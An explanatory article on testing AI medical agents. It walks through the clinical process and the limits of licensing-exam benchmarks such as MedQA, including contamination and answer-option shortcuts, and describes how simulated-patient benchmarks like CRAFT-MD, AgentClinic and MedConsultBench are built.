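# Testing AI Medical Agents on the Whole Clinical Process, from History-Taking to Follow-Up

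## What a medical encounter involves and how AI came to be tested on exams

A medical agent is a computer program that works through a patient's case in several steps, asking questions, ordering tests and proposing treatment. It is built around a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that writes replies to text, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Researchers have often judged these models' medical ability by the written exams doctors must pass to get a licence, and the best models now answer nearly all the questions correctly. Newer evaluations instead take an agent through the whole clinical process, which consists of history-taking, examination and tests, diagnosis, treatment and follow-up. Understanding these evaluations requires some knowledge of what a clinician does at each stage and how a mistake at one stage can cause harm at another.

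### The stages of an encounter

An invented patient, a 67-year-old woman, has had a cough and a fever for three days. She has pneumonia, an infection of the lungs, but nobody knows that yet. She also takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and has weak kidneys. She isn't hiding either fact, but she came about the cough and will mention them only if somebody asks.

The clinician starts with the history, an interview about the present complaint and its background. According to StatPearls (2026), an online reference work for clinicians, the background covers past illnesses and operations, illnesses in the family, social circumstances, allergies and current medicines. The same entry reports that a thorough history yields the right diagnosis in up to 74% of cases, but that figure comes from a 1986 study of patients with breathlessness and is better read as a ceiling than as an average.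 Asking about medicines also reveals conditions that patients don't think to report. Someone taking several vitamin supplements may have had weight-loss surgery, and warfarin suggests a condition such as an irregular heartbeat or an earlier clot.

The clinician uses the history to decide what to examine and which tests to order. For a cough with fever, that means listening to the chest, counting breaths, measuring blood oxygen and probably taking an X-ray. The history also affects what a test result means, because the clinician has to interpret it in light of the pre-test probability, which is the patient's chance of having the disease before the test result is known. Suppose a test catches 99% of people with some infection and wrongly flags 1% of people without it. If 1 in 1,000 patients with a similar history has the infection, a positive result means only a 9% chance of infection, since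 there are about ten false alarms for every true case. If 1 in 10 has it, the same result means a 92% chance. The National Academies' *The Diagnostic Process* (2015), a chapter by a US expert committee on diagnostic error, cites clinicians who ignored pre-test probability and mistook a false positive HIV screening test in a low-risk patient for a real infection.

The committee describes diagnosis as a loop. Clinicians gather information, interpret it, form a working diagnosis, ask whether they know enough, and repeat the process if they don't. The working diagnosis is often a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the complaint. For the 67-year-old woman, the list might be pneumonia, bronchitis, influenza, heart failure, and a clot in the lung. When the list shrinks to one or two conditions, the clinician checks whether the leading one explains all the signs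 and fits the patient. The aim is to reduce doubt enough to choose the next step well, which doesn't require certainty.

The clinician plans treatment using everything learned so far, including facts that had no bearing on the diagnosis. Follow-up comes next and can mean either the questions a patient asks after hearing the plan or the care she gets over later visits. Those visits can reopen the diagnosis. If the woman still has a fever after several days on an antibiotic, for example, the clinician has new information to consider. This is why the committee's model has an arrow from treatment back to information-gathering.

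A clinician who never asks the woman about her medicines or her kidneys can still examine her properly, order the right X-ray, diagnose pneumonia correctly and write notes that look complete. But the prescription could harm her. Several common antibiotics strengthen the effect of warfarin and can cause dangerous bleeding. The kidneys clear many antibiotics from the body, so a standard dose may build up in a patient whose kidneys are weak. A routine blood test would reveal weak kidneys, but it only helps if someone orders it and reads the result before prescribing.

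In other cases the omission undermines the diagnosis itself. StatPearls gives the example of a patient on chemotherapy who has a cough. Because her immune system is weak, the list of infections to consider is much longer than for a healthy person with the same cough, and a clinician who doesn't know about the chemotherapy starts with too short a list.

### Benchmarks, and why agents strain them

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that researchers can compare systems under the same conditions. In *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026) argue that, besides measuring performance, benchmarks define the problem and determine what counts as success. Most medical benchmarks have given a system a fixed input and scored its single response against a reference answer.

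That structure suits an LLM used to answer questions, where a doctor types in a case and reads the reply. It suits an agent much less well, because an agent helps choose its own inputs. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues give the example of abdominal pain in an emergency department, where the history guides the blood tests and the blood tests guide the scans. Two agents can reach the same diagnosis by different safe routes, and a third can reach it after ordering scans the patient didn't need. A benchmark that checks only the final answer gives all three full marks. Process-aware evaluation instead scores how an agent gathers facts, acts and revises, as well as its final answer.

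### The licensing question and MedQA

The best-known medical benchmark, MedQA, has the plain structure. Jin, Pan and colleagues assembled it from medical board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan, and described it in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020; journal version 2021). When people quote a MedQA score, they usually mean the English part, which has 12,723 questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), including 1,273 in the test set. The questions come from real exams and mock tests, all freely available online.

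American doctors take the USMLE in stages. Step 1 covers the basic sciences, Step 2 Clinical Knowledge covers diagnosis and treatment across the main specialties, and Step 3 covers managing patients without supervision (Siam, Varela and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking large language models on the United States medical licensing examination*). The questions typically offer five options. To stay within fair-use law, Jin and colleagues deleted one wrong option at random from each question, which raises the blind-guessing score from 20% to 25%. Google's Flan-PaLM, a general LLM from 2022, also scored higher with four options (67.6%) than with five (62.0%), according to Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*.

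Some MedQA questions test a single fact, but the more typical ones describe a patient and ask for the most likely diagnosis, the best treatment or the next test. One example in the MedQA paper describes a 27-year-old man with pain on urinating. The question gives his temperature, his urine results and the fact that he recently had unprotected sex on holiday, and the answer is chlamydia. In practice, a clinician would have to ask him about the unprotected sex, and StatPearls notes that clinicians frequently fail to take a complete sexual history.

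Here is an invented question of the same type, about the woman with the cough:

> A 67-year-old woman has had a cough and a fever for three days. She takes warfarin and has chronic kidney disease. Her temperature is 38.7 °C, and her doctor hears crackles over the lower right lung. A chest X-ray shows a white patch in the same place. What is the most likely diagnosis?
>
> A. Heart failure
> B. Pneumonia
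> C. Asthma
> D. A blood clot in the lung

The keyed answer is B. The question includes the patient's warfarin use and kidney function without anyone having to ask, and it ends before anyone writes a prescription.

### How exam scores became the usual proof

In 2020, the best system that Jin and colleagues tried answered only 36.7% of the American questions correctly. It searched 18 medical textbooks for relevant passages and passed them to a language model, which chose an option. Two doctors who checked a sample of 100 questions judged that the textbooks contained enough information to answer 88 of them, so missing knowledge was not the main problem.

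The turning point for public attention came in February 2023, when Kung, Cheatham and colleagues reported in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* that ChatGPT performed at or near the passing threshold on all three exams without specialised medical training. That summer, Singhal and colleagues reported that Flan-PaLM beat the previous best score on MedQA by more than 17 percentage points. They also had clinicians grade the model's free-text answers to patients' questions, but the exam score was easier to quote.

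Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, give several reasons why benchmarks became the dominant method. Benchmarks are cheap to run at scale, they allow like-for-like comparison between models and across years, and doctors and administrators already know what passing the USMLE means. Of the 39 medical benchmarks in their review, 21 test knowledge, 15 test something closer to practice, and 3 mix the two. Exams were never the only method. Of the 142 studies covered by the 2024 scoping review *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field*, 53 relied on test questions and 80 had medical professionals grade the output. Expert grading is hard to compare across studies because each has its own graders and questions. Exam percentages are easier to compare, which is probably why they became the headline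 figure.

Scores then rose until there was little room for improvement. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) compares earlier results with its own September 2026 tests of fourteen models, using 60% as the human passing mark on MedQA and 87% as the expert level. The best model scored 94.7%. The weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, still passed with 67.5%. A month later, *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) reported 96.86% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on a low reasoning setting, or 40 wrong answers out of 1,273.

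| Year of model | System | MedQA, US questions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Textbook search plus language model | 36.7% | Jin and colleagues |
| 2022 | PubMedGPT, trained on biomedical papers | 50.3% | Singhal and colleagues |
| 2022 | Flan-PaLM | 67.6% | Singhal and colleagues |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.1% | Nananukul and Kejriwal |
| 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 | 86.5% | Nananukul and Kejriwal |
| 2024 | o1 | 96.5% | Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026) |
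| 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol (low) | 96.9% | Freyer and colleagues |

The rows aren't fully comparable, because Vals AI, a company that tests models, used a random sample of 2,000 MedQA questions, while most others use the official test set. Even so, the scores clearly level off at the end. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because, it says, almost all recent ones score above 95%. That is a slight overstatement, since its own list, last updated in April 2026, has thirteen models above 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 92%. But a 2024 model still held first place on that list, so the test is of little use for ranking current models.

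Models still have room to improve on some written medical tests. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the best model that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested scored 83.8%, compared with 90% for human experts. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and found average accuracy of 78% on MedQA but only about 24% on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions. Their newest models date from around the end of 2025, so current ones may do considerably better. Harder questions can make some differences between models visible again, but they still supply the facts and have one keyed answer. Whether that format can measure clinical competence at all is a separate question from how hard the test is.

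### How medicine tests its own

Medical schools and licensing bodies use written papers to find out cheaply and fairly whether a candidate knows enough. To find out whether the candidate can practise, many also run an Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE), a format that Ronald Harden and colleagues developed in Dundee in the 1970s. Candidates move round a circuit of timed stations, where they might take a history, examine a knee or explain a diagnosis to a worried relative. Many stations have a patient actor, who is trained to play a scripted patient, and an examiner marks each candidate on a fixed scheme. Every candidate therefore meets the same patients and earns marks for the same things.

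The script allows an examiner to measure how well a candidate questions a patient. An actor playing the 67-year-old woman would volunteer her cough and fever but mention her warfarin and kidney problems only if the candidate asked. Because the examiner knows in advance what there is to find, the examiner can see what the candidate missed, which nobody can do reliably in an ordinary clinic.

Tests with patient actors have revealed mistakes by qualified doctors as well as students. StatPearls cites a 1998 study that used patient actors to assess 134 experienced primary care physicians, who frequently left out important parts of the history. An agent that doesn't ask about medicines is making a mistake that many doctors also make, which matters when comparing the two.

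The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) once included a practical part, Step 2 Clinical Skills, in which examinees spent a day seeing patients played by actors. Its sponsors suspended it in 2020 and permanently ended it in January 2021. MedQA contains only written questions, so a model that "passes the USMLE" on MedQA has not been tested on anything like those encounters.

An OSCE is expensive because it needs actors, examiners and rooms, and each candidate gets through only a limited number of cases. Running a model on 1,273 multiple-choice questions costs a few dollars at most. This difference is probably a large part of why AI researchers copied medicine's multiple-choice exams before the OSCE. To copy the OSCE at scale, they had to replace the actor with a simulated patient, a program that answers an agent's questions from a case record.

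## Why licensing-exam scores overstate clinical competence

People overestimate a model's clinical competence when they read a score such as GPT-6.1 Sol's 96.9% on MedQA as the chance that the model would manage a patient correctly. Exam questions come with much of the clinician's work already done, and they don't test much of the rest. Comparing an exam score with a score on a harder test doesn't show how large the overestimate is, because two tests usually differ in many ways at once. The most informative studies keep the case the same and change how they present it to the model.

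### The question writer has already taken the history

Whoever writes an exam question about the 67-year-old woman with the cough chooses which facts to include. Her temperature and the crackles in her lung go in, while her bad knee and her daughter's wedding stay out. The model doesn't have to find the important facts, and it can guess that a fact matters because it was included. The wording also helps the model, since the question writer uses "exertional dyspnoea" where a patient would talk about getting out of breath on the stairs. Shreya Johri, a doctoral student at Harvard, told Harvard Medical School that exam questions often contain "medical terminology or buzzwords that simplify the diagnostic process".

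Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, tried to measure how much it helps a model to be given the case already written out. Their test, CRAFT-MD (the Conversational Reasoning Assessment Framework for Testing in Medicine), turns a written case into an interview. One LLM plays the patient and answers in everyday language from the text of the case. The model under test asks it questions until it is confident, then gives a diagnosis. Johri and colleagues used 2,000 cases, 1,800 from MedQA and 200 about skin disease, and gave the same models the same cases in written form for comparison. The model either chose from four options or wrote its own diagnosis, which another LLM compared with the right answer.

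| Model | Written case, four options | Conversation, four options | Written case, no options | Conversation, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.0% | 62.7% | 48.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.7% | 46.7% | 37.5% | 16.9% |
| Mistral-v2-7b | 63.7% | 42.6% | 22.2% | 6.6% |
| LLaMA-2-7b | 39.5% | 31.9% | 16.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-4 lost 19 points when it had to interview the patient, even though it still had the four options to choose from. Some of the loss came from having the facts scattered over a conversation. When the researchers condensed each conversation into a single paragraph and asked again, accuracy rose from 62.7% to 66.9%. The paragraph contained only what the patient had revealed, so the other 15 points must have a different cause. Dermatologists who read 45 of GPT-4's conversations about skin disease judged that it had gathered the complete relevant history in 71% of them, and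 that it had stopped at a point where one diagnosis stood out as the most likely in only 53%. Mistral-v2-7b did slightly better when it asked nothing and diagnosed from the patient's opening complaint (44.8%) than when it interviewed the patient (42.6%).

Poor questioning probably explains only part of the 15-point drop. The instructions told the models to ask about symptoms, medical history, medicines and family history, but left out examination and tests. MedQA cases often include blood results and examination findings, which a patient can't be expected to recite, so some of the drop may reflect facts that the interview was unlikely to produce. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* supports this explanation. It applied CRAFT-MD to neurosurgery board questions, and accuracy also fell in conversation but improved once an added agent gave structured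 access to objective clinical data.

All four models in the table are long out of date, so the 19-point drop is weak evidence of how far the score of a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra would fall. The cases, models and options were the same on both sides of the comparison, so it still establishes that a written case can hide a large weakness in interviewing.

### The options narrow the search

A doctor who sees the woman with the cough has to think of pneumonia, while a model answering the exam question only has to choose it over heart failure, asthma and a blood clot. The model can do that by eliminating the other options or by recognising a diagnosis it would not have produced unprompted.

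Removing the answer options from the written cases cut GPT-4's accuracy from 82.0% to 48.6%, a larger drop than switching to an interview caused. With both changes, it named the right diagnosis in about a quarter of cases.

Removing the answer options lowers the models' scores partly because it makes some questions ambiguous. An exam writer needs only enough detail to make one option better than three others, and the medical experts working with Johri and colleagues found cases that fitted several diagnoses without the options. The models scored higher when the researchers kept only cases with a single possible diagnosis. Dermatologists, however, scored about the same on the skin cases with the options (86%) as without them (87%). They were still unsure about many of the public cases and thought they would have needed a picture to be certain.

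Few other studies ask the same question both with and without answer options. *ClinEdge* (2026), a set of 32 unusual cases from real patients, does so for six cases, keeping the patient and scans the same. Six cases are too few to measure how the options affect scores. Its designers found a good way to make multiple-choice questions harder, by using wrong answers that AI systems had given when they were shown no options.

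Yesil Science's *Medical AI fails at real-world clinical reasoning* (September 2026) reported a more striking contrast, with models scoring above 90% on multiple-choice questions and barely 60% on open-ended ones. It was describing *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* by Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), which later appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*. The study's Bones and Joints benchmark has 1,245 questions on orthopaedics and sports medicine, which Yesil Science mistook for patients. Of these questions, 230 come from two Chinese qualifying exams, and the other 1,015 concern 203 patients at eight hospitals.

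The high scores come from text-only exam questions and the low ones from hospital patients, whose cases include X-rays and other scans, so the fall from 90% to 60% isn't the effect of removing the options. Wang and colleagues also asked multiple-choice questions about the hospital scans, and the leading image-reading models scored between 20% and 40%, when guessing would give 20%. Models that can't read images received the radiologist's written report instead and did much better than the image readers on open-ended diagnosis, with MedGPT, a Chinese medical model, scoring 83.3% and DeepSeek-R1 scoring 70.0%. Much of the drop came from 2024 models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, failing to read scans. Treatment was hard even with the written report, and DeepSeek-R1 scored only 53.3% on it.

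### Nothing has to be asked, ordered or revised

Exam questions are independent, so a model that gets a diagnosis wrong loses one mark and starts the next question with a new patient and correct facts. In a clinic, the mistake stays in the notes. Treatment depends on the diagnosis, which depends on the tests that someone chose to order.

Small error rates add up quickly over a chain of steps. Suppose that an agent gets each of the five stages of the clinical process right 90% of the time, and that a mistake at one stage does not affect the chance of a mistake at another. The agent would handle only 59% of patients without an error (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). At 95% per stage the figure is 77%, and the agent would need almost 98% per stage to get nine in ten patients through all five without an error.

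The 59% assumes that errors at different stages are independent, which won't hold in real cases. If the agent failed at every stage on the same difficult tenth of patients, 90% of patients would still get through all the stages without an error. If no patient had more than one error, only 50% would. Real errors probably follow both patterns, because a wrong diagnosis makes a wrong prescription more likely, but a fever that won't go down can also prompt a clinician to reconsider. An exam doesn't test whether a model would carry a mistake forward or catch it.

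Cha, Zhao and Zong (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases*, scored the same model answers both by question and by case. They used 189 cases from the Chinese national licensing exam, each with two to four questions about one patient, for a total of 473 questions. A physician judged that in 156 of the cases the later questions built on the earlier ones. The case score is stricter because a model passes a case only if it answers every question about that patient correctly.

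| Model and release date | Questions correct | Whole cases correct | Whole cases expected from independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 89.9% | 79.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, September 2024 | 89.6% | 76.2% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, June 2025 | 85.8% | 71.4% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 83.5% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

GPT-4o answered more than four in five questions correctly but got at least one wrong for a third of the patients. Cha and colleagues conclude that models decline when they have to answer several interdependent questions, but a simpler explanation is that more questions give a model more chances to make an error. The last column shows how often each model would get every answer in a case right if its errors fell at random, given its average accuracy on cases of that length. These estimates are within about three percentage points of the actual results,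 so the added chances for error account for nearly all of the gap between accuracy per question and accuracy per case. There is no sign of a further weakness in handling sequences.

The design couldn't have revealed such a weakness anyway, because each question went to the model in a separate conversation, so a wrong diagnosis could not affect the answer about treatment. The case scores are best read as ordinary exam accuracy counted by patient rather than by question. An agent that has to work from its own earlier decisions could do worse, or better if it notices its mistakes.

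### Some of the questions may be in the training data

LLMs are trained on large amounts of text, much of it from the web, where MedQA's questions were already public. If the training data includes a question and its answer, which researchers call contamination, a model can reproduce the answer without working it out.

Contamination, where test questions appear in a model's training data, is hard to detect without access to that data. Johri and colleagues checked their 2,000 cases with a method called MELD, which gives a model part of a question and measures how closely its continuation matches the real text. They found no overlap with GPT-4's training data. A close match is strong evidence of memorisation, but a model may remember the answer to a question without being able to recite the text, so finding no match proves little. Johri and colleagues therefore also wrote 100 new skin cases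 that had never been public. Models again did better on the written versions than in conversation, so contamination can't explain why they do worse when they have to interview a patient. The result doesn't show how much contamination adds to a MedQA score.

Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested models for memorisation in *Context Matching is not Reasoning*. They shuffled the answer options in questions that the models had already answered correctly. A model that had worked out that a patient has pneumonia would choose pneumonia wherever it appeared in the list. Large models mostly did, but small ones, such as the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, often changed their answers. Wen and colleagues infer that the small models were repeating a memorised answer without adapting it to the new order. The small models held up better when the researchers reworded the questions, which suggests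 that they had the medical knowledge but weren't using it. Since readers can't tell from a score whether a model worked out its answers or memorised them, a high score from a small model deserves particular suspicion.

It is unclear whether the largest models were trained on the test questions, because their developers rarely disclose their training data. Wen and colleagues think any public medical benchmark has probably ended up in that data.

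### Surface patterns can stand in for medicine

A model can also do well on a question it has never seen by learning patterns in how people write exam questions. Wen and colleagues tested for this by removing the correct answer. In the question about the woman with the cough, that would mean deleting "Pneumonia" and seeing whether the model objects or chooses heart failure. All eight models often chose a wrong option on questions they had answered correctly in their original form, even when "None of the above" was on the list. When the instructions mentioned that every option might be wrong but the list didn't include "None of the above", most models gave a sound answer less than 40% of the time. The models included OpenAI's o1, and none is newer than early 2025. Wen and colleagues had no human comparison group, and they concede that candidates trained on exams would also struggle with a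 "None of the above" option, but doctors often see patients who have none of the likely diseases.

*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) runs newer models through a series of stress tests. It appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*. The first test used quiz questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) that should be impossible to answer without the accompanying picture, and removed the picture. Guessing among the five options would give 20%, but GPT-5 scored 37.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did about as well. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it mostly declined to answer, as a careful doctor would.

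A model can score above chance without the picture because a patient's age and symptoms make some diagnoses likelier than others. A further test makes that explanation harder to accept. The researchers kept the question and the right answer but replaced the wrong options, one at a time, with other plausible ones. GPT-5's score without the picture fell steadily and reached exactly 20%, the chance rate, when all four wrong options were new. If the text had pointed to the right answer, the new options should have mattered less, unless they happened to fit the text better than the old ones. The original set of options probably contained clues to the right answer. Replacing one wrong option with the word "unknown" raised GPT-5's score from 37.7% to 42.9%. "Unknown" was the honest answer without the picture, but the model seems to have ruled it out and chosen among the remaining options.

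With the picture restored, replacing the wrong options in the same way raised GPT-5's score from 66.3% to 90.9%. The journal's editors had presumably chosen wrong options that resemble the right answer, and the substitutes were easier to rule out. Multiple-choice scores therefore depend heavily on how the wrong options are chosen.

The researchers also replaced the image with one that matched a different option, which changed the correct answer but not the text. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. So the models followed the new evidence about half the time. In the models' written reasoning, the researchers found correct answers based on features the image didn't contain.

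Shuffling the answer options did little damage, lowering GPT-5's score by less than six points without the image and raising it slightly with the image. All of these tests used questions with images, which MedQA doesn't have, so they can't measure how much shortcuts add to a MedQA score, but they do show that models as recent as GPT-5 take shortcuts when an exam format allows them.

### Scores near the ceiling stop carrying information

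The best models have similar scores near the top of MedQA, and a one-point lead amounts to only 13 questions. Some of the answers still marked wrong may be disagreements with the answer key rather than mistakes. When Wang and colleagues used questions from Chinese exam banks, their experts reviewed the official answers and revised them to match current clinical guidelines.

The model that scores highest on an exam can also do worse than others on more realistic work. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* summarises a *Nature Medicine* comparison of general-purpose models with two reference tools for doctors. Gemini came first on US licensing questions with 97.4% but scored 79.3% on open-ended medical conversations, where GPT led with 88.0%.

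Licensing exams also test little beyond diagnosis and choice of treatment. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) sorts medical uses of AI into five categories that clinicians have checked, including writing clinical notes and communicating with patients. A perfect exam score would leave most of these categories untested.

### The gap between exam benchmarks and practice benchmarks

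Gong and colleagues reviewed 39 medical benchmarks and reported that leading models scored 84–90% on tests of knowledge and 45–69% on tests closer to practice. Nobody gave the same models the same cases in both settings, so the gap doesn't measure how much a model's score falls when the test becomes more like practice.

The three practice benchmarks that Gong and colleagues highlight have little in common with MedQA or with each other. DiagnosisArena (45.8%) tests diagnosis in difficult cases. MedAgentBench (69.7%) measures the share of tasks an agent completes in a simulated electronic health record. HealthBench (60%) is based on replies in 5,000 conversations, graded against criteria written by 262 physicians, so its percentage is closer to a share of available marks than to a share of patients handled correctly. The scores also come from different models. A hard exam can produce a lower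 score than an easy practical test, as MedXpertQA's 24% average shows. Gong and colleagues explain that their ranges are the lowest and highest published values and that the benchmarks differed too much for a pooled estimate, so their conclusion that they have quantified a "knowledge-practice gap" goes too far.

The ranges also go out of date quickly. Gong and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2025. In the later *Nature Medicine* comparison, GPT scored 88.0% on HealthBench, which is within the review's range for knowledge tests. Either the gap on that benchmark has closed or it was never stable.

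CRAFT-MD's fall from 82.0% to 62.7%, which Gong and colleagues also cite, is better evidence of an actual drop. Their review is more useful as an overview of what researchers have been testing. It cites an earlier survey of 761 evaluations of LLMs in medicine, only 5% of which used data from real patient care.

### What the exams are still good for

Exam scores still have value. Wen and colleagues found many problems with multiple-choice tests but recommend keeping them, because they are quick to run and can be scored unambiguously with little medical expertise. CRAFT-MD is harder to reproduce because it uses one LLM to simulate the patient and another to grade the diagnoses, and both can introduce errors that an exam with an answer key avoids. Dermatologists judged the simulated patient's answers relevant and complete 94% of the time, and the grader agreed with experts in 93% of cases.

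Exams are also good at screening out weak models. With multiple-choice options, the four models in CRAFT-MD rank in the same order in conversation as on the written cases. In the study by Cha and colleagues, the smallest version of Qwen2.5 got 74.4% of questions right but fewer than half of the patients. Researchers don't need a simulated clinic to rule out such a model.

Clinical competence also requires knowledge. Asking a patient about her medicines won't help an agent that has not learned that some antibiotics strengthen warfarin. A low exam score is therefore strong evidence against a model, but a high score shows only that it meets one requirement.

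Exam scores are a poor guide to progress. When Johri and colleagues compared two versions of Mistral, a small model, the newer one scored almost 20 points higher on written cases with four answer options but slightly lower in conversation without options.

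## How a simulated patient works

A simulated patient, which takes the place of the actor in an OSCE, needs a case record, a rule for which parts of it to reveal in response to each question, a supply of test results and a way to end the conversation. Designs differ on all four, and changing the number of turns allowed can halve an agent's score.

### Where the cases come from

Exam questions are the easiest source of simulated patients because they already describe a patient. For *AgentClinic*, Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to sort the contents of 215 exam questions into structured case files, then checked every case by hand. They made further cases from hospital records and from 120 diagnostic puzzles with images in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

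*AutoMedic* (Oh, Park and Kim, 2025) automates the conversion of exam questions into simulated patients. Many questions don't describe a usable patient, so it first has GPT-4o reject those about research participants, abstract mechanisms, general facts or pictures that the text doesn't describe. More than 90% of MedQA questions passed this filter, but only 10–15% of questions in three other sets, including MedMCQA, did. Medical professionals judged 24 of the questions themselves and mostly agreed with the filter.

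Hospital notes are second-hand descriptions of real patients. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) uses them to test MIRA, an agent that works inside a simulated electronic health record (EHR), the computer system hospital staff use to read results and place orders. The 574 emergency cases come from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. The simulated patient receives the "history of present illness", the part of the notes that describes how the complaint began and developed.

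Medical schools also publish the scripts they give to patient actors. Liang, Qiu and colleagues collected 1,073 articles from MedEdPORTAL, an open repository of peer-reviewed teaching material, for *Evaluating Large Language Models in Dynamic Clinical Decision-Making with Standardized Patient Cases* (2026). They judged 613 of these suitable for a text simulation, which gave them 1,638 scenarios because one article can describe several patients. Their benchmark, MedSP1000, keeps the educators' 24,602 marking points.

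*MedConsultBench* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from a team at the Chinese internet company Meituan, starts from 35,792 anonymised online consultations between doctors and patients in 17 clinical departments. The consultations average 13.1 messages and are labelled with the speaker, department, diagnosis and medicines prescribed. The researchers extracted from them the patients' facts, the questions doctors ask and the order in which doctors usually ask them, which they use for scoring.

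The writer of a discharge summary, like the writer of an exam question, already knew the diagnosis and probably favoured the facts that support it. In an online consultation, the doctor was still working out the diagnosis, but the transcript contains only what came up in the chat.

| System | Case source | What releases a fact | Test results | End of the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedConsultBench | Online consultations | Match with a question template | Only those in the patient's own facts | Up to 20 history turns, then three more stages |
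| AgentClinic | Exam questions, hospital records, journal cases | An LLM's judgement | A separate LLM | 20 turns at most, then a diagnosis |
| AutoMedic | Exam questions | An LLM's judgement | A separate LLM, existing results only | 20 turns at most, then the exam question |
| MIRA's patient agent | Hospital notes | An LLM's judgement | The hospital record | The agent admits the patient |
| MedSP1000 | Teaching cases | An LLM following a script | A separate LLM, existing results only | The case has no further stages |

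### Dividing a case into facts

MedConsultBench, by Qiao and colleagues, divides its cases most finely, into "atomic information units", statements too small to split further. For the 67-year-old woman with the cough, these might be "fever for three days", "takes warfarin", "chronic kidney disease" and "no chest pain". Absent symptoms count too, because they can rule out a disease. An LLM extracts the statements, software groups similar ones and standardises them, and clinicians review the result. Each unit has labels, such as its type or whether it is a warning sign that needs urgent attention. The units let the researchers see which question produced which fact.

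The other designs divide the information in a case according to who would know it. In AgentClinic, one LLM plays the patient and is given the symptoms and history, a second is given the examination findings and test results, and a third, the moderator, is given the correct diagnosis. The agent under test starts with little more than an instruction to evaluate a patient with, say, chest pain.

AutoMedic's profiles follow the same plan, but exam questions often leave out background that a patient would know, such as family history or smoking. GPT-4o fills these gaps with plausible inventions and is instructed not to change the right answer. It never invents test results, because many of the questions are partly about deciding which tests matter. Experts rated 21 of the profiles for faithfulness, completeness and plausibility, giving an average score of 3.46 out of 4. This is reassuring, but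 the sample is small.

For MedSP1000, Liang and colleagues wanted to rule out invented material. They had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, copy the teaching documents into four folders, one each for the agent under test, the patient, the clinical environment and the marker. Codex then deleted from each folder whatever that role shouldn't see, so every remaining sentence is in the educators' own words. It also checked the folders for leakage, meaning any text that gives away a marking point.

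### Choosing which fact to release

MedConsultBench releases facts by a fixed rule. The researchers converted doctors' questions from the consultations into lists of numbers that place similar sentences close together, then grouped them into 100 clusters. Each cluster became a template, such as "onset time", "severity" or "medication history". During a test, the simulator finds the template nearest to the agent's question, looks up the matching facts in the case and inserts them into a ready-made reply. Asking the woman about her regular medicines would reveal that she takes warfarin, but the agent would learn of her kidney disease only if it asked about past illnesses.

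The rule makes tests repeatable and stops the patient from volunteering too much, but even a good question gets a stock deflection if it falls outside the templates. The appendix describes an LLM that sorts questions into 18 broad categories and picks only the main intent when a question covers several. If the simulator works that way, an agent that asks about medicines and past illnesses together would get an answer about only one of them.

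An LLM playing the patient copes better with unexpected wording. However, it has all the patient's facts from the start, and only its instructions keep it from revealing them, so the choice of LLM can affect the result. To test this, Schmidgall and colleagues kept GPT-4 as the doctor and changed the LLM playing the patient. The doctor's accuracy was 52% with a GPT-4 patient, 48% with GPT-3.5 and 46% with Mixtral, an open model. GPT-3.5 patients often just restated the question as a denial. When the doctor asked a GPT-4 patient about recent infections, it mentioned several colds and a stomach bug.

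The explanation is plausible, but a four-point gap across 215 cases is about nine patients, which could be due to chance. Schmidgall and colleagues sensibly recommend testing each agent against several patient models.

### Supplying test results and examinations

AgentClinic's second LLM acts as a "measurement agent". The doctor asks it for a blood pressure reading or a chest X-ray, and each request uses up a turn. Clinicians who read the dialogues noticed that the agent sometimes left values out, in one case returning only two items from a full blood count. Schmidgall and colleagues acknowledge that an LLM could also make up results, and suggest using a database instead.

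MIRA's test results come from a database. The agent chooses from 246 blood tests, 28 urine tests and 176 microbiology tests, and the software returns the first result on record from the patient's first 24 hours in hospital. AutoMedic and MedSP1000 deliver results through an LLM, which is instructed to report a missing result as unavailable.

A simulated patient that doesn't invent test results avoids giving the agent false findings, but the agent then gains nothing by ordering a useful test that the original doctors didn't order. The answer "unavailable" may even be a clue that the test wasn't needed.

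MedSP1000's environment LLM also controls how the patient's condition changes. Teaching cases often have several stages, such as arrival, a sudden deterioration and the response to treatment. The agent signals when it has finished a stage, and the environment LLM moves the case to the next stage only if the source documents contain one.

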